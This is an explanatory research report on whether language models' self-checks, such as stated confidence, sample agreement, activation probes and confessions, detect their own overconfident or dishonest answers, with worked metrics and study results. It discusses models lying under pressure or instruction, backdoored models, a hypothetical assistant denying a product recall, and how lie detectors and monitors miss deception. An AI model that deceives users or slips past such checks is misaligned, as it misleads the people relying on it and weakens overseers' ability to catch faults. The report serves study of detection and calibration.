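# Can a language model's self-checks catch its own dishonest or overconfident outputs?

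## What is a self-check, and what would count as reliable?

A self-check is any component that judges a language model's output using that same model's words, probabilities, repeated samples or internal activations. Developers build self-checks because language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, and checking every answer by hand would often take more effort than the answers are worth. Self-checks are already common: coding agents review the changes they write, tool-using assistants decide whether their own proposed actions are safe to run, and safety pipelines have a model approve its own output before a user sees it, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues describe in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). Whether a self-check works depends on which fault it is meant to catch and how we count its failures.

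### A pipeline with a check in it

Suppose an appliance maker uses a language model to answer questions on its help page. A customer asks whether a certain heater can run from an extension lead, and the model writes an answer. A checking step then gives the answer a suspicion score between 0 and 100. If the score is below a threshold the company has chosen, the customer sees the answer. Otherwise, the question goes to a member of staff.

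A language model is a neural network, a function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that training tunes bit by bit to reduce its errors. It reads and predicts tokens, which are words or word fragments (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get from the text to these probabilities, its layers compute intermediate numbers called activations. Software then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

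Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous quantity of data. They then refine it in post-training, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training shapes both the model's answers and what it writes when someone asks about them, which is one reason to treat those remarks with care as evidence. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before the final answer.

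### Overconfidence and dishonesty

The help page can go wrong in two ways that look the same to the customer.

A model is overconfident when its stated or implied confidence exceeds how often it is right. If it attaches "95% sure" to a hundred answers and only seventy are right, it is overconfident, even if every answer is sincere. Overconfidence has to be judged over a set of answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong, so a single error proves little.

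*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy, which is holding a false belief, from lying, which is stating something that conflicts with one's belief in order to make someone accept it. Intent is hard to establish in a machine, so many detection studies drop that condition and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false. From here on, "dishonest" refers to knowing falsehoods, and not to misleading truths or omissions. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can still be true, as *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, a model that wrongly believes a heater is dangerous and calls it safe has been dishonest, even though the heater is safe.

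The two faults can overlap, as when a model estimates that a claim is 60% likely to be true but states 95% confidence in it. But a model with less of one fault does not necessarily have less of the other. Ren and colleagues ranked 27 models from early 2025 and earlier by training compute, then correlated those ranks with the models' ranks on accuracy and on honesty under pressure. The correlation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more when a prompt gave them a reason to.

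Two cases on the help page show why a check for one fault can miss the other.

In the first case, the company's instructions to the model include a recall notice for the heater and an order to discourage returns. A customer asks whether there has been a recall, and the model says no. If the question is asked ten times, the model gives the same denial every time, with high token probabilities, because the instructions leave little doubt about what to write. A check that looks for uncertainty therefore doesn't flag the lie.

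In the second case, the maker lowered the safe load for its extension leads after the model's training data ended, so the model gives the old figure. Because the model believes this figure, even a perfect lie detector would not flag the answer. *Truthful AI* (2021) made this point before most current detectors existed: a system that becomes deluded in unfamiliar conditions could say many false things that it believes, and a lie detector would not reveal the problem.

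Whether a self-check catches a confident lie can depend on how the check is worded. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models report how likely each answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). On one set of ethical scenarios, they instructed the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to give a false answer and report the highest confidence it could justify. Its deceptive answers averaged 0.85 for commitment and 0.05 for belief. A check that asked for belief would have caught these answers, most of which would have passed a check that asked for commitment.

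Asking a model how strongly it believes its answers can also fail to flag false ones. The same team tested models with a backdoor, a trained response triggered by an irrelevant cue such as a female name in the message. Two of these models reported mean belief of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. Asad and colleagues suggest that such models behave as though they believe the trained answer, which would make it a mistake rather than a lie, but a self-report cannot establish which it is.

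All research on machine dishonesty has to infer what a model believes, because nobody can look that up the way they can look up whether an answer is right. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a belief to the model on any of three grounds: clear evidence in the conversation itself, a change of answer once the pressure is gone, or a training history that the model could only have fitted by learning the fact.

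Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that everything such methods label a lie is one. They told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim was sincere. A model playing a role can also say false things without deceiving anyone. Labels for lies are therefore less reliable than labels for plain errors, and so are the miss rates calculated from them.

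### What a self-check can read

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's confidence into four families, by whether they use token probabilities, stated confidence, consistency between samples, or internal states. Checks for dishonesty and faulty work need a somewhat wider scheme, so this report sorts self-checks into five kinds by the information they use.

Some self-checks use stated confidence, a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes out in words or numbers. This needs one extra line in the prompt and works with any model, including those available only as an online service. Others use token probabilities, which come from the same computation as the answer. However, the developer has to expose them, and they measure how predictable the wording was, which is not quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true.

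Other self-checks sample several answers to one question and measure how far they agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six of ten samples give the most common answer, so the score is 0.6. Exact matching fails on free text because it counts "Paris" and "the French capital" as different answers. Semantic entropy instead groups the samples by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary.

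In a second reading, the model reviews its finished work for faults or rates its correctness or risk. This is the usual form of self-review in coding tools. The model can point to a faulty line, whereas a confidence figure can only suggest that there may be an error.

Checks that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, use a probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns from examples to predict a property such as truth or deception from those activations. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and one token and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Probes require access to the model's internals and correctly labeled examples.

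Finally, a confession is a separate report that someone requests after the answer, in which the model describes where it fell short. Unlike a second reading, which examines the work, a confession covers the model's conduct, which may include things the work does not show.

Real systems mix these methods. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask the model whether it lied in its last message and use a probe to read its activations as it answers yes or no, so the verdict doesn't depend on the answer alone.

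These kinds of self-check may not measure the same underlying quantity, so a good result for one may not carry over to the rest. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this on five small Qwen2.5 models with factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with both sample agreement and probe scores (0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while those two agreed moderately with each other in most settings. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the exact figure may not transfer, but the result is still a good reason to judge each kind of check on its own evidence.

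### How far a check depends on the checked model

An external verifier is a checker that does not depend on the model being checked, such as a different model, a test suite, a proof checker or a search of sources. On the help page, it might look up the heater in the official recall register. Such a check compares claims with the facts, so it would catch both the lie about the recall and the outdated load figure, but it would not show which one was the lie.

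Reading a model's output does little to verify claims the model makes about itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the example of two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Both deny having a certain hidden goal, in the same words, but only one of them has it. That model is lying and the other is being honest, and it is impossible to tell which is which from the text alone.

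Self-checks can have many degrees of independence. Khullar and colleagues distinguish three arrangements in which a model judges its own work: in the same reply that produces the work, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context where a user presents the work. The model tends to be more lenient when the conversation presents the work as its own. This also affects how to test a self-check. An on-policy test has the checker judge outputs that the same model has just produced, while an off-policy test uses stored or borrowed outputs and can make the checker look better than it will be in use.

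Using a different model as the judge does not make a check fully independent of the model being checked. One detector that Cooney and colleagues evaluate is GPT-5.5 Pro reading another model's chain of thought. The checked model wrote that evidence, so if its reasoning leaves out the lie, the judge has much less to go on. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their probes with monitors that see an agent's actions but not its reasoning, which removes some of the agent's influence over the evidence. Even a test suite is independent only if the checked model did not write the tests.

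### Counting the failures

Once the threshold is in place, a check can fail in two ways, and each has its own rate:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{bad outputs that pass}}{\text{all bad outputs}}\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{good outputs that get flagged}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

Balanced accuracy combines them. It is the average of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs passed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

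$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\left[(1-\text{miss rate})+(1-\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a threshold. It is the probability that the check gives a random bad output a higher suspicion score $s$ than a random good one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{bad}}>s_{\text{good}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{bad}}=s_{\text{good}})$$

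Suppose the help page uses stated confidence as its check, treating low confidence as high suspicion, and withholds every answer whose confidence is below a cut-off. Ten hypothetical answers show how the measures work.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Cut-off at 80% | Cut-off at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | yes | shown | shown |
| 2 | 98% | yes | shown | shown |
| 3 | 97% | yes | shown | shown |
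| 4 | 96% | yes | shown | shown |
| 5 | 94% | yes | shown | shown |
| 6 | 93% | no | shown | shown |
| 7 | 92% | yes | shown | shown |
| 8 | 89% | no | shown | withheld |
| 9 | 84% | no | shown | withheld |
| 10 | 56% | no | withheld | withheld |

Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in every pair except answers 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Despite this high AUROC, the page shows three of the four wrong answers to customers when the cut-off is 80%, giving a miss rate of 75% and a balanced accuracy of 0.625. Moving the cut-off to 90% lowers the miss rate to 25% without causing any false alarms, and the AUROC does not change.

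AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a pipeline compares each score with a fixed threshold. If the checked model starts giving every output a score ten points higher, the AUROC stays the same even though the old threshold no longer works. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A company that can tolerate flagging only 1% of good answers needs to know the catch rate at that threshold, which can be low even when the AUROC is high. If the scores of good and bad outputs both follow bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of bad outputs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

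Cooney and colleagues found this in models trained to lie, where one probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. That is close to the 0.54 that the same bell-curve arithmetic gives. They also found that an earlier headline result depended on how its threshold was set. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged whole replies by their average token score. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate to 73.2% with no change to the probe.

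For overconfidence the question is whether the numbers mean what they say. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, use three measures. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared error, and the calibration gap is the same average without the square:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2\qquad\qquad \text{gap}=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)$$

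A gap above zero is overconfidence. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model minimises its expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25% scores 0.1875, which makes a useful floor for such tests. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $K$ bins by stated confidence and averages the distance between mean confidence $\bar p_k$ and actual accuracy $\bar y_k$, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_k$:

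$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\right|$$

For the ten answers, the mean confidence is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. The Brier score is 0.27. With ten equal bins, the ECE is 0.30, and with twenty it is 0.32, because the result depends partly on where the bin edges fall.

A check can also have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 60% for every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.24, both better than before, but its AUROC would have dropped to 0.5 because all the scores were identical. The Brier score equals reliability (calibration error) minus resolution (how well the score sorts right answers from wrong ones) plus a term for the difficulty of the questions, so a check like this can be identified by its low resolution. On 842 questions for which they had all the signals,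 Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070). But it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), because it mostly stayed near the models' average accuracy. Sample agreement would therefore be better for deciding which answers to withhold, despite its worse ECE.

### Two standards of reliability

None of these measures includes a threshold for reliability. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which require very different levels of performance.

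Under the weak hope, a detector gives auditors useful evidence, and moderate accuracy is enough because they combine it with other findings. The detector can even respond to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, rather than to lying itself. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. The paper's example is a claim, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. A safety argument could depend on such a claim, and would fail if the claim were wrong.

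The weak hope may be enough, because people ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the beliefs behind it. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and then even an honest answer would not reveal the goal. The case for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous kind of misalignment may need a model that knows its goal and keeps to it across many conversations. One bad action is hard to tell from a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model also had a bad goal would suggest that more harm is coming. Cooney and colleagues aim at the strong hope, but in their experiments current methods fall well short of it, while the weak hope remains plausible.

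The same distinction applies to overconfidence. If a confidence score ranks answers somewhat better than chance, the appliance maker can use it to decide which ones staff should read first. But if customers will act on an answer marked "97% sure" without staff reviewing it, that figure must be accurate for the questions customers ask and at the threshold in use. How far a pass can be trusted also depends on how common bad answers are to begin with.

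It is hard even to test whether a self-check for lies meets the higher standard. A fair test needs examples in which we are certain the model believed the opposite of what it said, and showing that is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed, and a detector's miss rate on those may be a poor guide to its miss rate on lies that no method has found.

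## Does a model's stated confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones?

In tests so far, large models' stated confidence often separates their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, but it can be far too high. When small models rate their own reasoning step by step, the ratings carry almost no information about correctness.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask it to add a percentage to its answer. In a variant, the model picks from a list of phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", and the tester converts its choice to a number. In another method, called P(True), the tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Some agent software also prompts the model for a confidence score after each step of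 a chain of thought, so that the software can backtrack when the score drops.

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which most later work cites as a starting point. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the paper is early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when given a suitable prompt.

The way a model is asked for its confidence can greatly change how well calibrated it appears. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models exam questions with four options and asked for their confidence in each option in turn. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the expected calibration error was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with phrases. A claim about a model's confidence is therefore hard to interpret without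 the question used to elicit it.

### What outside data can correct

Suppose the appliance maker from the earlier example finds that answers marked "90% sure" are right only 60% of the time. It can recalibrate the confidence figures without changing the model by having staff check a few hundred answers, then replacing each stated figure with the percentage of answers at that level that were right.

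Recalibration doesn't change the order of the answers, or the AUROC, as long as higher stated confidence still maps to higher corrected confidence. Two answers that both have a stated confidence of 95% also stay tied, whatever figure replaces the 95%.

The correction also works only on questions like those used to fit it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic problems.

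To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. Life tables give the real probability. With a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, when the real probability was 9.6%. A correction fitted on easy questions would have raised the models' confidence further.

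### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and forecast its chance of success on each. It then worked on them until 1 September 2026, with access to the literature, numerical tools and parallel copies of itself. A solution counted only if it had been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

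Eight of the problems had already been solved before the forecasts, and five had faulty statements, which left 87. The mean forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.714, so the problems it solved tended to have higher forecasts than those it didn't.

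The published counts imply that forecasting 10.3%, the overall success rate, for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.093 (lower is better). Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its ten-point band gives 0.083, which is optimistic because the same 87 outcomes are used both to set those rates and to score them. Nearly all of the improvement from recalibration therefore comes from matching the overall success rate, rather than from the model's ability to tell which problems it will solve.

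The forecasts can also serve as a filter that passes only problems above a cut-off:

| Pass if forecast is at least | Problems passed | Failures let through | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87 | 78 of 78 | 0 of 9 |
| 0.60 | 45 | 38 of 78 | 2 of 9 |
| 0.70 | 26 | 20 of 78 | 3 of 9 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 13 of 78 | 5 of 9 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 6 of 78 | 6 of 9 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 of 78 | 9 of 9 |

At a cut-off of 0.75, the filter misses 17% of the failures and wrongly flags 56% of the solved problems, for a balanced accuracy of 0.64. Failures were so common to begin with that 13 of the 17 problems that pass are still failures, so passing doesn't guarantee success. The filter would still be somewhat useful to a mathematician deciding what to try first, since 24% of the problems above the cut-off were solved, compared with 7% of those below it.

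The model made these forecasts before its attempts, so they measure how well it can predict its own success. Recognising a failed proof after writing it may be easier, but the forecasts don't measure that. Khaitan and colleagues found that the high forecasts often went wrong because the model treated a plausible reduction as a proof. The one conjecture forecast at 90% was reduced to a set of inequalities that remained unproved.

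The ranking result of 0.714 is also uncertain. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine successes were not independent. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems together, on a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also had no record of how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, its forecasts would have partly caused the successes they predicted.

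### A more favourable test

Frontier models do better on short questions with a known answer. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They divided the questions equally among spatial reasoning, multi-step calculations, identifying a particular word in a well-known text, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

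Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875.

That baseline is a little misleading, because all of these models were right far more often than one time in four. A fairer comparison is a model that gives the same answers but states its overall accuracy $a$ as its confidence in each one, which would score $a(1-a)$. The table makes this comparison for five models that answered every question.

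| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence is informative even though it falls below the guessing baseline, and Claude Opus 4.6's is very informative. Flash-Lite would have done much better if it had stated 55% confidence every time. It was among the newest models tested, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration.

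The good scores may not fully carry over to the help page. ffrench-Constant and colleagues do not report AUROC, and their four categories differ enormously in difficulty. A model could earn a low Brier score by stating 25% for the unknowable facts and nearly 100% for the calculations, even if it could not tell a right calculation from a wrong one. Customers' questions about heaters vary less in difficulty. The test also has only 200 questions, all in English with four options, and its results may not hold for long answers or conversations.

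### Confidence during reasoning

A model can make an error at one step of a long task and continue smoothly from there. If its confidence fell at that step, software could stop the model and have it try again. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether confidence falls at such steps.

Four small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After every step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each attempt with a reference solution and located the first wrong step in 2,017 attempts.

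At the first error, each model's mean confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Flagging errors by a ten-point drop would therefore miss 91% of them even for Llama, the best case. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so the balanced accuracy of this test would be about 0.52.

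An AUROC for this task needs careful interpretation, because every step from the first error onwards counts as off track, so later steps are more likely to count as off track. The step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. When Theron compared only steps at the same position, the model's confidence in the solution so far scored between 0.500 and 0.561, so the step number was a better error detector than the model's stated confidence.

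The models did correct more of their mistakes when given a low confidence figure. Theron cut off solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the two confidence figures with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The share of solutions that reached the right answer was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher with 10% than with 95%. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50% raised the share to as much as 38.5%, in Phi-4. So these models can sometimes correct a mistake that they give no sign of having detected.

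The same treatment damages sound work. After a correct step, a false 10% made the models reopen reasoning that needed no repair, and with the added instruction Llama's success rate fell by 22.8 points, from 76.2% to 53.4%. Theron derives how accurate an outside alarm must be before injecting doubt pays off. If doubt raises the success rate by $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ after a wrong step and lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ after a right one, the share of alarms that are correct must exceed

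$$\pi^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}}+\Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama with the instruction, a correct alarm gains 15.9 points and a false alarm loses 22.8, so at least 59% of alarms must be correct to avoid a net loss. The minimum is 81% for Mistral and 21% for Phi-4, though Phi-4's loss is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Alarms based on a model's own step-by-step confidence could not reach the minimum for Llama or Mistral unless errors were already very common.

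### How far the small-model results carry over

Theron cautions that the findings may not apply to models above 70 billion parameters or to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length and often to backtrack. Larger size did not help within the range tested, since Phi-4, the largest of the four models, had an AUROC exactly at chance. But Phi-4 has only 15 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

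Studies of confidence in whole answers suggest that constant near-100% confidence is partly a trait of smaller and older models. On the life-expectancy questions, Michael and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The reasoning models' confidence also tracked question difficulty much more closely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model in each generation always had the better Brier score, and that GPT-5 scored worse at its lowest reasoning setting (0.141) than at the two higher ones (0.117 and 0.121).

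Capable models can be confidently wrong when a cue misleads them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. Within five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness. Lee chose the three texts because they run against stereotype, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a model can be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones when the same false cue produces both the answer and the confidence.

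Theron's near-chance figures therefore don't apply to the final answers of frontier models, for which the evidence is better. None of these studies tests whether a frontier model's confidence drops at the step where its reasoning fails. A developer who wants to prune reasoning based on such a drop would have to measure it on the model in question.

### Why training produces overconfidence

Part of the cause is how developers grade answers during training. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected reward of $p$, while declining to answer earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that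 this makes guessing worthwhile however poor the odds. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training doesn't push the model to state it accurately.

The reward used in training can also favour confidence. Many chat models learn from a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people would prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues (2025) that reward models tend to score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, which directly trains chat models to be overconfident. Lee summarises a similar account by Xie and colleagues (2026), in which training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while optimising a reward raises confidence.

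*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed several models through training on example answers and found that their token probabilities often rose from one pass through the data to the next while the quality of their answers fell. In reinforcement learning, the choice of reward clearly matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models under several reward schemes and found that they became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. The trend was similar across models and datasets.

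Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training to measure the overall effect. When they measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer options, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised calibration error by another 2.7 points.

They also found that the models placed 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence, on average, in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and it improved both calibration error and Brier scores. But both measures can improve simply because confidence falls for every answer, so they don't show whether the change also helps distinguish right answers from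 wrong ones.

### What calibration training has achieved

If a reward that ignores confidence is part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract the squared error from the usual reward, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

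$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The first term grows with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, but here that strategy earns 0, which is never better than $p^2$. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.22, so the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

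Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary correctness training, and AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets the AUROC was 0.68, but the calibration error was 0.21. That is less than half the error after ordinary training, but still too large to treat the model's stated confidence as a literal probability.

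One of their baselines again shows how different ranking and calibration are. The ordinarily trained model's average token probability for its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the specially trained confidence, but its calibration error was 0.36. Someone with access to those probabilities and a few hundred checked answers could have obtained a useful ranking and reasonable calibration without further training.

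Later work found one reason such rewards often achieve less than they should. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in twenty, even when they were wrong. They prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model uses it. In one run with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model mostly used a few high values, and its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a mathematics test where its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

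To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 attempts at each training question and give each attempt a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They balance the examples so that low targets are as common as high ones, and train on these before starting reinforcement learning. On mathematics, this lowered calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, compared with using the reward alone. On other kinds of question, AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, and calibration error was still 0.18. Without reinforcement learning, the first stage improved calibration on those other questions but lowered AUROC from the untrained model's 0.66 to 0.61.

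Cacioli (2026) accidentally found the same need for low-confidence examples in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554, although a probe on its activations reached 0.805. Cacioli trained the model to state how often it had answered a question correctly over ten samples. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so almost every target was high and the AUROC fell to 0.509. Including the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%. Because Cacioli added these questions after seeing the first result, the second result needs replication.

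Calibration training has therefore substantially improved stated confidence in models of up to about 8 billion parameters, especially on the kind of question used in training. The gains in ranking right answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar questions are smaller, and developers have no checked answers to those questions to recalibrate with.

### Whether deceptive answers carry lower confidence

All of this concerns honest mistakes. Whether confidence also drops when a model lies probably depends on what the confidence refers to, given the previous section's distinction between belief and commitment.

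In their most relevant tests, Asad and colleagues put models under pressure or gave them conflicting incentives, but never told them to say anything false. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, deceived in roughly a fifth to a half of these cases. The models' ratings of how likely their answers were to be correct separated deceptive replies from the rest with an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on two benchmarks, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Qwen's ratings of how firmly it could defend its answers reached only 0.73 and 0.72. For both models, token probabilities also did worse than the ratings of correctness.

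If scores again follow bell curves and an overseer can accept false alarms on 10% of honest replies, an AUROC of 0.88 means catching about two-thirds of deceptive replies, and 0.72 means catching about a third. Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99, but those pool replies from prompts that ask for falsehoods with replies from prompts that do not, so the score may partly reflect which prompt the model received.

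When Asad and colleagues showed the models their own answers in a fresh conversation, mean belief was still lower for the deceptive answers (between 0.16 and 0.56) than for the others (between 0.77 and 0.81), so the prompt alone did not cause the low belief. This suggests that asking about an answer again, without the instructions that produced it, could be a practical check. But the check may be detecting falsehood more than deceit. The model that labelled the replies had the correct answers and mostly labelled replies that agreed with them as honest, so nearly all the deceptive replies in this test were also false.

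The confidence that readers see is the least useful kind for detecting deceptive answers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, people said they would rather follow the one with the higher commitment score. Fine-tuning Qwen on unethical choices raised its commitment to deceptive answers but barely changed its reported belief in them. Users would therefore have found the answers more convincing, while an overseer who asked the model about its belief would still have had a warning.

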